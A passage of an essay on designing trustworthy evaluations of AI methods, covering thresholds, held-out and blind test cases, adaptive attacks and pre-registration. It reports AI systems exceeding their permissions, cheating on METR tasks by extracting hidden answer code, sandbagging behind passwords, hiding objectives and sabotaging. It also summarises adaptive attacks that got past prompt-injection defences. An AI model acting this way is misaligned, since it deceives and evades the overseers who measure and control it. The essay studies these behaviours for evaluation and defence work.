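A reported rate of zero therefore means little without the number of cases tested. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed their permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and the later GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases. Twenty cases with no violations would be very strong evidence that Astra's true rate is below 48%, but it would take about 300 to rule out a true rate of 1%.

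### Showing that accuracy has not fallen

Item 5 of the rule requires evidence that something did *not* happen. The usual statistical test is badly suited to this because it measures whether an observed difference is too large to be due to chance. An author who wants to find no loss of accuracy can run a tiny test, in which almost any difference could be due to chance.

In equivalence testing, the author first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The author then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. A very small test makes equivalence harder to show, because it gives a wide interval.

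Gringras registered a margin of ±2 points before comparing how six models performed on safety questions inside different programs. The results show that whether a difference is statistically significant and whether it is large enough to matter are separate questions.

| Comparison | Difference in score | Distinguishable from zero? | Within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that has the model reason and act in turns, against asking it directly | −0.8 | Yes | Yes |
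| Program that splits the task into pieces, against asking it directly | −7.3 | Yes | No |
| Two question formats, on factual recall | −1.0 | No | Not shown |

With about 60,000 scored answers in the main study, Gringras could detect a difference of 0.8 points and establish that it was too small to matter. The last row comes from a much smaller experiment. The difference there could have been due to chance, but it could also have been more than 2 points, so it would be wrong to report it as "no effect".

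For the method against false agreement, only a loss of accuracy matters, so the author needs only one side of the margin, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test. Suppose training changes whether the model is right on about 6% of questions, with nearly as many answers getting better as getting worse. On 100 questions, the author could measure the same accuracy before and after and be unable to rule out a loss of 4 points. On 1,000 questions, the uncertainty shrinks to about 1.3 points. An observed loss of half a point would then pass, a loss of 1 point would be inconclusive, and a loss of 4 points would fail. This item therefore needs far more than the 124 conversations that are enough for item 4.

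The margin needs justification, because a two-point difference may be negligible in an assistant that recommends films but not in one that answers questions about drug doses.

### When the scoring rule changes the result

A threshold and a large sample do not help if the author can still choose how to score the answers. Gringras had a model judge the replies, and calculated how the results would have differed if refusals had been detected by keyword instead. This cruder method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

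A starker example comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* summarises a model's ability as its 50% time horizon, which is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR gives each model many software tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and reads off the task length where the curve crosses 50%.

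In June 2026, METR (2026) ran these tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
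| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR already had a rule that clear cases of cheating count as failures. In its November 2025 report on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found 14 such cases in 385 runs, and re-scoring them as failures cut the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. It again called this its standard methodology in June 2026. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol under this pre-existing rule is therefore 11.3 hours.

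The rule keeps an evaluator from picking whichever figure is most convenient, but it doesn't make the figure reliable. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement, and warns that its tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. If the objective had been to show that the model's time horizon was below 16 hours, the verdict would be inconclusive, because the estimate of 11.3 hours is below that limit but its interval extends to 40 hours. METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, rather than these figures, when it judged that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals.

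Neither discarding the awkward runs nor counting cheating as failure is neutral. Discarding the runs did the most damage to the estimate's precision and left METR with no data on several of the long tasks, which matter most for a long time horizon. Counting cheating as failure is cautious if the aim is to show how capable a model is, but less so if the worry is that the model is dangerously capable, since finding hidden source code also takes skill. In 2025, METR calculated the time horizon both ways and found that the difference did not change its conclusions. This is a good check for any author to plan, because a verdict that holds either way is much easier to trust.

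### One model, two test set-ups

The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs it to compare AI models with people. The foundation's report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the model's best score as 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in a second one. The standard set-up is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. In the second, the model also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories instead of losing them. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the second set-up.

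When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the news site The Decoder reported that the official leaderboard allowed no custom software around the model and gave every model identical instructions. Under those rules, Astra's score is 62.7%. OpenAI, which has a stake in the result, later made the case for the second set-up. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how staff, puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8%, found that the official software threw away the model's reasoning after every move. When they kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

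OpenAI's complaint is worth considering even though it came after a bad score, because the two settings are general features that the company uses in its own products rather than ones designed for these games. By contrast, The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using software designed for one game, scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

ARC Prize now publishes scores from both set-ups and labels them. The standard set-up shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and the other shows what a model can do with the features its maker built for it. An evaluator could use either as the primary measure, provided they choose it beforehand and use it for the baseline too. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different set-ups. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it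 had done so itself, and gives the fair comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize also caps its spending at $10,000 per run, but its policy sets no consequence for exceeding the cap. All twelve Astra results on the hidden games cost more than that, from about $17,300 to $49,800. A limit like this needs a rule for whether a run that exceeds it is void, incomplete or fine.

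### Where thresholds come from

The most direct source of a threshold is the amount of harm people are willing to tolerate. Suppose users make 100,000 false statements a day to a company's assistant, one endorsement in 500 leads somebody to do something harmful, and the company decides that it can accept at most ten such cases a day. The highest acceptable rate is then

10 / (100,000 × 1/500) = 5%

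Critics can dispute each input, and one in 500 would probably be a guess. But a critic who thinks the true figure is one in 100 can work out that the threshold should be 1%, and that a clean test would need 299 conversations instead of 59.

A threshold can also come from current practice. If the best existing method leaves a rate of 8%, a new one has to do better than that. About 500 members of the public played ARC Prize's games, and ARC Prize set the standard for each level at the median number of moves among those who completed it. Astra needed fewer moves than that on 96% of levels in the second set-up. Leaving out people who never finished affects the standard, as would using the fastest tenth of players. Such thresholds are weak when current practice is terrible, because a method can beat it and still do too much harm to use.

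Often a threshold can rest only on expert judgement. Giving reasons for that judgement lets other experts challenge it before the test. In its 2025 report, METR projected how far OpenAI's models might advance in six months and put the upper limit below a time horizon of 20 hours, a level it considered too low for the catastrophic risks it was studying. No experiment had established that this level was too low, but METR gave reasons, including that models had done worse in messy real situations than on its tasks. ARC Prize also gives reasons for the margins it uses to check whether a submitted system does about equally well on public and hidden puzzles. It allows a gap of 10 points on the first version of its benchmark but only 3 on the second, because the public and hidden puzzles are much closer in difficulty in the second version.

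Having three verdicts largely answers the objection that a sharp line is arbitrary, whatever its source. A method that endorses 4.9% of falsehoods is practically as good as one that endorses 5.1%, so it would seem absurd to approve one and reject the other, but with three verdicts this almost never happens. If a method can fail at most two of 124 conversations and still pass, the first method would pass 5.4% of the time and the second 4.5%, and the usual verdict for both would be inconclusive.

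The line can still separate two nearly identical *results*, since two endorsements pass and three do not. Publishing the count and the interval beside the verdict mostly solves this problem, because a reader who would have drawn the line at 7% can see that three endorsements would have passed. The company must either release the model or hold it back, so it has to draw a line somewhere. If it draws the line after seeing the results, the line is no less arbitrary, and the company chooses it knowing whether the method will pass.

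Gringras raises a different objection, which moving the threshold would not resolve. A score that combines several safety tests may be too unreliable for any decision to release a model. Gringras estimated the reliability of one such score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, so the score could be nearly useless or very good. An author whose overall score may be this unreliable should set a separate threshold for each test.

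## Who chooses the test cases

The decision rule for the method against false agreement fixes a measure, a threshold and a population, but it doesn't list the 124 conversations. Nobody needs to know which ones they are until the model is finished, and it is better if the author doesn't, because knowing them may lead the author to fit the method to them unintentionally. The conversations can be drawn at random, or chosen by an outside organisation, the organisers of a contest, or an opponent who wants the method to fail.

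### A random draw

With a random draw, the author knows the population and the procedure but not which cases will be drawn. The author freezes the trained model, and a colleague then draws 124 conversations from the month's logs, using a random seed that nobody could have predicted, such as the next lottery result. This avoids the circularity of authors writing their own test scenarios, and it gives the most direct estimate of how often the method fails in ordinary use.

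The estimate holds only for the population sampled. Kaur requires the test inputs in any safety evaluation to represent the inputs the model will receive in deployment. Logs from March won't contain the kinds of conversation that people start having in September, perhaps because the new model contradicts them and they argue back.

Random draws tend to miss rare failures. Suppose the model always gives way to users who claim to be doctors, and these users make one in 1,000 of the false statements in the logs. A random sample of 124 false statements has an 88% chance of including none of theirs. The author can sample these users separately, but only after thinking of them. A weakness's rarity in the logs also offers no protection against an attacker, who can find one sentence that makes the model misbehave and use it every time.

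### Cases that somebody else keeps

An outside organisation can write or collect the cases and withhold them from the method's author. The author then knows what kind of case to expect and how the scoring works, and may see a few practice examples. ARC Prize does this with its puzzle games, some of which are public and some hidden. The organisation can also deliberately include rare and difficult cases, which a random draw might miss.

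The arrangement fails if the cases leak. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, the custodian has to send the cases there, which gives the developer a copy. The developer could instead give the custodian the model, but it may refuse. Outsiders also cannot check secret cases for mistakes, so they have to trust the custodian's competence as well as its honesty.

### Blind challenges and protein structure

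In a blind challenge, many teams attempt the same unseen cases at the same time. The best-known example concerns proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. Laboratories can determine a shape by experiment, but this is laborious, so researchers also write programs that predict it from the sequence of amino acids. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested these programs every two years since 1994. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes the procedure:

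1. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures that they have not yet made public.
2. The organisers release the sequences of those that are suitable for the contest.
3. Teams submit their predicted structures.
4. Independent assessors judge the predictions blind, using standard measures, and rank the teams.

The teams know the task but not the answers. The answers come from experiments, so nobody can shape them to suit a method. CASP16, the 2024 round, drew 110 research groups with 200 methods, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*. They made over 128,000 submissions on 101 targets.

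In the 2020 round, the deep learning system AlphaFold2 largely solved the problem for single proteins, often matching the accuracy of experiments. Biologists could judge this from CASP's results instead of relying on the developers' claims. CASP also records the programs' limits. For complexes, in which several molecules bind together, *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the targets to high accuracy.

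That assessment also shows why a blind test still needs a fixed criterion. Teams could submit several predictions for each target. Two groups ranked highest when the assessors counted each team's best prediction, but their lead shrank when only the first one counted. Counting the first prediction is more informative for practical use, because a biologist who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of several predictions is best. If a team could choose the scoring rule after seeing the results, it would choose the one that favored it.

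CASP depends on a supply of protein structures that have been determined but are not yet public. *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* reports that 56 laboratory groups offered 103 structures, 46 of them from the United States. The targets are whatever laboratories happened to be studying, so a score on them does not estimate accuracy for proteins in general. Each target can be used only once, because its structure then becomes public.

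A similar challenge on the *functions* of proteins needs no secret answers, because its organisers collect predictions and then wait for new experiments. A challenge on false agreement could work the same way. Teams would submit finished models by a set date, and the organisers would test them on conversations that took place later.

### An opponent who knows the method

In computer security, an opponent may study the method before designing the test cases. The opponent then knows more than the author did, since the author had to guess what people would try.

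Much of the evidence on this comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model misclassify them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference. They defeated six completely and one partly, within the limits on the attacker that each defence's designers had assumed. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen defences they examined. The designers of those thirteen had tried to adapt attacks to their own defences but missed ones that worked.

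The same thing has happened with defences for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of them. Some are meant to stop users from getting forbidden content out of a model, and others to stop hidden instructions, in an email for example, from diverting the model from its user's task. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The success rate against one defence, MetaSecAlign, rose from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% with adapted ones. Adapted attacks got past PIGuard, the most resistant of four filtering systems tested, 71% of the time.

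They also ran a competition with over 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the fixed attacks never succeeded, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario. A defence tested only against the fixed attacks would have had a perfect score.

These figures don't estimate how often real attacks succeed, because Nasr and colleagues gave themselves plenty of computing power, chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, and didn't pick the 12 defences at random. A company that faces mostly casual misuse would learn more from a sample of its own logs, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can block unsophisticated attackers. But the papers that proposed the defences had claimed, or let readers assume, that they would also work against attackers who knew about them, and one success by such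 an attacker is enough to refute that.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which describes Google's work on its own models, gives the same reason for adapting attacks to the defence. Fixed attacks are a useful baseline, but a real attacker who knows the defence will work around it.

Authors sometimes attack their own methods to test them. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) accepts that a low success rate for fixed attacks means little until an *independent* attacker has adapted to the defence. Its adaptive attacks used a different model from the one under attack, but the defence's designers set them up. All 12 attempts to get an unauthorised action approved failed. This would be weak evidence by itself, but the paper also reports an exhaustive check of the rule that blocks such actions. An exhaustive check removes the need to choose cases,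 at least for the parts of a system small enough to allow one.

### Fixing the conditions and leaving the attack open

The author should specify in advance the claim and the conditions under which an opponent may attack it, but not the attacks themselves, because those would give the author a list of things to defend against. The conditions include what the opponent knows, what access they have, how many attempts they get, and what counts as success. Within those conditions, the opponent can try anything.

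The number of attempts can decide the result. Suppose each attempt to make the trained model endorse a particular falsehood has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. Against the same model, an opponent will succeed with about 10% of falsehoods given 10 attempts at each, 63% given 100, and 99% given 500. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) therefore ask evaluators, in their survey of 373 studies, *EvalSafetyGap*, to report results for numbers of attempts set beforehand.

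The result of a test also depends on what the attacker knows. Nasr and colleagues got past a defence called MELON 76% of the time without using any knowledge of how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it. A designer who wants to rely on secrecy can say so and claim protection only against attackers who don't know the design, but that claim no longer holds once the design becomes public.

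The conditions also protect the author. Opponents have an incentive to claim success, since breaking a defence makes for a good paper. An automated scorer may also count a success where there was none, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. In the running example, the author could require the user's statement to be plainly false and have two raters confirm each endorsement, so that an opponent couldn't win with a trick question.

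If the attack fails, the method may be strong or the opponent may be weak. A failed attack is evidence of strength only if the opponent would have broken a weak defence more often than a strong one. Kaur considers an opponent that would break a weak defence 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. By Kaur's calculation, one failed attack by this opponent provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean results from a fixed set of prompts used to tell whether the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 or half that. These rates are illustrative, and evaluators rarely know the real ones, but they can at least test the same opponent on a defence they know is weak. If the opponent can't break that either, its failure against the new defence is little evidence that the new defence is strong.

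### Blind audits of models with planted flaws

Researchers can use the same idea to test the people and tools that look for flaws in AI models. One team trains a hidden flaw into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. The first team knows the right answer, which it almost never would if the flaw had arisen naturally.

Marks and colleagues ran an influential exercise of this kind in 2025. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how four human teams investigated a model that had learned to exploit biases in the scoring system companies use to train assistants, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the teams found the hidden objective. The paper's replica of the model was harder to investigate. Two techniques that had revealed something about the objective in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from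 the original model revealed almost nothing from the replica.

Two later exercises had opposite results. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect models that deliberately do badly on tests of ability. A red team produced five models, two of which underperformed unless the input contained a password. The other three were harmless, but two of them had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might look suspicious. The red team also chose the tests, and a referee enforced rules on both sides. To establish that each underperforming model was hiding ability, it had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password on at least one test. To win outright, the auditors had to put the probability of underperformance at 90% or more for both underperforming models and at 50% or less for the other three, and give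 understandable evidence for each accusation.

After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They had flagged all three harmless models, and the only model they confidently approved was one they should have flagged. The organisers then let them train the models as well, without telling them how they had done. This time they classified two correctly, still below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. Taylor and colleagues later found techniques that might have helped, but warn that success after learning the answers is not strong evidence that the auditors could have won.

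*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports much more success at Anthropic. The team trained three models to sabotage the company's work, then gave these and two harmless models to one of the company's researchers. Working with an automated auditing agent, the researcher correctly identified all five within two hours. The agent's summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur, and the researcher caught the other two by reading individual transcripts.

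The results probably differ more because of the opponents than because of the auditors. The red team in the first exercise was trying to defeat the auditors, but nobody had trained Anthropic's saboteurs to hide. Treutlein and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to overt sabotage. An auditing method's score needs to be reported with the instructions given to whoever built the models.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that people can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Recruiting enough expert auditors for reliable statistics is also hard. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replace the people with an AI agent that can start afresh each time. They built 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviours between them, including deferring to users who are wrong, and ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set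 of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right, which is lenient but the same for every tool. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool.

The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviours. Averaged over the tools, it was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Tools that inspect a model's internal workings helped somewhat on the easiest type, but lowered success by three or four percentage points on models with the strongest training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, none of which had that training. Tuning the tools to those 12 may therefore explain part of the drop, though some of the models with the strongest training were hard to audit with any tool.

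### Builders and breakers

Some proposals concern AI systems that don't exist yet, so nobody can test them by experiment. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, evaluates such proposals with two roles in its 2021 report on getting a model to reveal what it knows. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" describes a plausible situation in which it would produce a bad result. The breaker may assume that training turns out in any unfavourable way consistent with what people already know. The builder then has to revise the strategy or start again.

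Suppose a builder proposes to prevent false agreement by rewarding a model whenever human judges rate its answers as honest. The breaker replies that the model might learn to predict what the judges will believe. It would then answer like an honest model on questions the judges can check, but repeat their mistakes on others. The builder can't dismiss the objection on the grounds that no one has seen this happen, because the strategy was supposed to work even in bad circumstances.

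As in a security test, the goal stays fixed and the breaker is free to choose the case. The procedure can eliminate an idea in an afternoon. But a strategy that survives has only survived the cases the breaker thought of, and the builder and breaker are often the same few people. The procedure can also reject ideas that would have worked in practice, if the breaker's assumptions are too pessimistic. It is therefore better for deciding which ideas deserve an experiment than for showing that an idea works.

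### Gaming, wear and faulty tests

People can aim at a criterion they know in advance. Ulurmak and Kurban connect this with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, a developer judged only on false agreement can train a model to dispute everything, or to answer so vaguely that raters can't tell whether it agreed.

Hiding the cases doesn't prevent this, because the model has learned to satisfy the measure rather than a particular set of questions. A second measure makes it harder. The rule for the running example, for instance, also requires the model to accept true statements. Evaluators can also keep one measure out of training. Taylor and colleagues barred their red team from training models directly against detectors that use a model's internal activity, to represent a developer who had kept those detectors out of training.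 The detectors gave better signals than reading transcripts did, though the harmless models' odd habits still caused false alarms.

A hidden test set becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody leaks it. Developers learn a little about the cases from each score, and if they submit many versions, they can keep the one that happened to do well on those cases, much as an author can publish the one comparison in twenty that came out well.

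The custodian can keep the test cases useful for longer by limiting submissions and reporting only the verdict, without the score. Eventually it has to replace the cases, as CASP does every round. Ulurmak and Kurban describe a benchmark, LiveBench, that draws on recent sources for the same reason. New cases may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the baseline needs to be rerun on them too.

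Finally, the test itself may be faulty. Taylor and colleagues' red team had to drop a noughts-and-crosses task for two of the five models because runs kept timing out, which made the tests very slow or made the score depend on the computer. Labels can also be wrong. Suppose six of the 124 statements labelled false are actually true, because the labeller relied on an old encyclopaedia. A perfect model would accept all six, which would count as six endorsements and make the verdict inconclusive.

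Two people should therefore check every label before anyone runs the model. Some errors will still be found later, usually because an author reviews the failures. Correcting only those labels can raise the score but not lower it, since any errors that helped the method are among its passes. Someone who doesn't know which model wrote which reply should therefore check a random sample of the passes too. That person should also apply each correction to the baseline and report the result under both the old and new labels.

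## Recording the criteria and handling changes

A dated record lets readers check that a criterion was set before testing. Without one, an author who chose a 5% threshold in June after seeing a rate of 4% could write "we set the threshold at 5% before testing", just like an author who had set it in March. Medical researchers set up the first registries of clinical trials in the 1960s, but Søgaard and colleagues explain that these were originally for recruiting patients. They trace pre-registration in its current sense to parapsychology. In 1974, Martin Johnson, an editor of the new *European Journal of Parapsychology*, introduced a policy that experimenters should define their problem, hypotheses and experiment before starting.

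### What a usable record contains

AsPredicted, a website for registering studies, asks researchers whether they have already collected data, what they expect to find, and how they will measure and analyse it. It also asks which observations they will exclude and how many they will collect. van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, reprint this form and propose similar ones for research on language technology. The AsPredicted form suits an experiment on people. A record for a newly designed method also has to identify the finished method, or the author could swap in a better version after a bad test. For the method against false agreement, it might look like this:

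| Part of the record | Entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Date and version | Version 1, 3 March. The author will freeze the final model by 31 August. | Replacing the model after a bad test |
| Criteria | False agreement below 5%, with the limits on side effects from the decision rule | Switching to a kinder measure |
| Sampling rule | 124 conversations from September's logs, drawn using the first lottery result in October | Drawing again after an unlucky sample |
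| Analysis | Two raters who don't know which model replied. Hedged agreement counts as agreement. | Reclassifying awkward replies |
| Failure branch | What the author will do and publish if the method fails or the result is inconclusive | Calling a failure "promising" |
| Amendment rule | Who may change the plan, until when, and where they must log the change | Silent revision |

Authors most often leave out the failure branch. For this test, the author could write that if the model endorses 11 or more of the 124 falsehoods, the abstract will report that the method missed its objective, and the company will keep its current model. If the model endorses between 3 and 10, the abstract will call the result inconclusive. The author will then test the model on about 600 new conversations, with a stricter pass mark, and publish both results. This is easier to write in March than in October, when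 an author with a failed method and a deadline will find reasons to describe the result more gently.

The author can't fill in every row before designing the method. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes two records for research that trains models to make predictions. Before training anything, researchers complete the first record, which covers the question, the outcome they will predict, the data, the measure of success and the baselines. They complete the second after choosing their final model but before running it on the test data.

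The first record matters even if nobody touches the test data early, because a researcher can still make the problem easier. Hofman and colleagues give an example from earlier work on predicting how often people share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten shares can be right almost 100% of the time, because very few posts get that many. A model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both during training could publish the first as a success and drop the second, and the test on fresh data would still look sound.

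### Making the record hard to alter

The simplest protection is a public registry, which date-stamps the plan. Most registries let researchers keep a plan private until they publish, to protect their ideas. But an author could then privately register five plans with thresholds of 1%, 2%, 5%, 8% and 12%, and reveal only the strictest one the method passed. Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that nothing can stop a dishonest researcher from doing this, or from "registering" a study that has already finished. Making each plan public on the day it is registered prevents authors from hiding the other plans, but it doesn't prevent them from registering a finished study.

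In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the study begins. The reviewers may ask for changes, and once they accept the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan or report where they departed from it. The journal then has its own copy of the plan. The authors also have less reason to cheat, since the paper will be published even if the method fails. The review may catch a flaw in the design while it is still easy to fix. But it takes up reviewers' time and is too slow for a project that changes direction every two weeks.

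An author who needs to keep the plan secret can post a cryptographic hash of it, which is a short string of characters that a program computes from the file. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. The author can post the hash in March and the plan in October, and anyone can check that the two match. The hash doesn't show when the author wrote the plan, so the author has to post the hash somewhere they can't backdate it.

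The test program can also enforce the plan. Each time it starts, it computes the hash of the protocol file and stops if the hash differs from the registered one. This catches an author who changes a setting between runs without thinking. An author who controls the program can remove the check, so it works best when somebody else also holds a copy of the protocol.

### Three preprints that recorded their own failures

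Three preprints from the summer of 2026 used these devices and reported results unfavorable to their authors. Each describes its author's own conduct. They show that the practice is feasible but do not establish that it is common.

*Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) studies a very small language model that answers questions about cause and effect. On some problems, the model represents the correct causal structure internally but answers as if correlation were causation. Xun wanted to find where this happens and correct it. Before collecting the data for each stage, Xun hashed and archived the thresholds, test problems, analysis and the sentences the paper would print for each possible outcome. Any amendment had to be filed before the data it applied to were collected. Xun used MD5 for the hashes, but people can deliberately construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, so a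 newer function such as SHA-256 would have been safer.

The first part succeeded. Replacing the model's internal activity at the best location restored 89% of the missing behaviour, above the 50% threshold. The second part failed twice. A detector meant to switch the correction on when needed did so for none of the 2,400 answers that needed it. Xun then applied the correction to every answer, and a measure of the model's pull towards the wrong answer fell from 0.38 to 0.26, but it had to fall to 0.08. The pre-written sentences committed Xun to reporting a failure. Without them, an author could have called the drop a 31% improvement and written about "partial release".

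*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) studied models that write tests for software. To measure how good the tests are, a program plants small defects in the code and counts how many the tests catch. One model writes the first set of tests, then a second "critic" model sees the defects they missed and writes more tests to catch them. Otterson predicted that the critic would help, and that a critic from a different company would help more. Otterson fixed the hypotheses, test programs and success criteria before any paid run and used software to enforce the freeze. Otterson also declared in advance that a null result on the second prediction would be published.

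The second prediction got no support once a fault in the protocol was corrected. An early analysis had seemed to confirm it, with odds against chance of around 10^65 to one by the usual test, but a limit on the length of replies had been cutting off the wordier model. Freezing the protocol had not prevented this, because any mistakes in a protocol are frozen with it. A review of the completed analysis found the fault. The critic caught 105 defects that a single round of tests had missed, but a later review found that each set-up had started from its own randomly generated tests, so luck in the first round could explain part of the difference.

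Otterson publicly registered a second experiment, rather than reinterpreting the old data, and did so before writing the program to run it. This time, every set-up started from the same first round of tests. The critic caught an average of 78% of the remaining defects, with a 95% interval from 59% to 94%. The critic from another company did somewhat better than the one from the same company, though a single run accounted for much of the difference.

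A failure branch is useless if nothing can trigger it. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) studied a technique that changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. Pinto asked whether a dose chosen in ordinary chat has the same effect when the model works as an agent with tools. Pinto registered a method for forecasting the difference and reported that it failed on new data. Pinto also compared the registered plans with the software and found some branches that no code in the project could have produced. One screening rule had a second condition that the program never checked.

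Authors can guard against this with little effort by running the analysis program on three invented data sets before the test. One should pass, one should fail and one should be inconclusive, and authors can check that the program returns the right verdict for each.

### Whether registration changes results

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

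This is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin rule out tougher comparisons in the later trials as an explanation, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. They can't rule out that ordinary heart care had improved so much that a new treatment had little left to add. The institute had also become more involved in running trials. They say their design does not allow causal conclusions. Twelve of the 25 later trials also received their first funding before 1997, the year of the law that created the registry, so registration can't have influenced how those trials were designed and at most fixed their main outcome before publication.

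A second finding is more persuasive because it comes from within the registered trials. Twelve of the 25 reported a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, nearly half the trials could have claimed success, not far below the 57% before 2000. This doesn't prove that earlier researchers switched outcomes, but seven of the 30 earlier papers did not state a main outcome, so nobody could have detected a switch in them.

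The largest gap comes from psychology. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers. The results supported it in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. *Preregistration in practice* summarises two other comparisons, which grouped all kinds of pre-registered study together and found smaller gaps (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%). A registered report removes two sources of false success, because the journal can't reject a disappointing result and the author can't easily change the hypothesis. Ordinary pre-registration still lets the journal reject disappointing results, which may be why those gaps are smaller.

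None of these comparisons randomly assigned researchers to register or not. People may choose a registered report when they doubt the hypothesis, for instance because they want to check a famous finding, and that would lower the share of positive results even if registration had no effect. A low share also isn't good in itself, since a journal full of implausible hypotheses would have one too. Still, hardly any field can be right 96% of the time about questions worth asking, and Scheel and colleagues think that less selective publication and fewer false positives plausibly explain part of the difference.

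Brodeur and colleagues (2024) examined whether the amount of detail in a registration matters, using nearly 16,000 test results from randomised trials in leading economics journals. They looked for signs that researchers had nudged their results over the threshold of statistical significance. Registered studies as a whole showed about as many signs as unregistered ones, but those that had also filed a complete analysis plan showed significantly fewer. Here too, researchers chose what to file, so the difference may arise because careful researchers both write detailed plans and leave their results alone. But the finding fits the way registration is supposed to work, since an entry that gives only a title and a general aim leaves the author free to choose everything else.

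*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and about equally novel and creative, which suggests that registration does not make research dull, despite a common worry that people will register only what they are sure of. Hofman and colleagues offer more direct but weaker evidence. They asked machine learning researchers to use their two-stage record on an example problem, and concluded that several might have overestimated their models' accuracy without it.

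### When the paper departs from the plan

A record of the criteria is useful only if somebody compares it with the published paper. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did this for every trial in five leading medical journals, all of which had endorsed a standard that requires correct reporting of outcomes. They found 58 misreported trials and sent the journals a correction letter about each. According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, they checked 67 trials, published over about four months. The trial reports left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so, on average more than five of each per trial.

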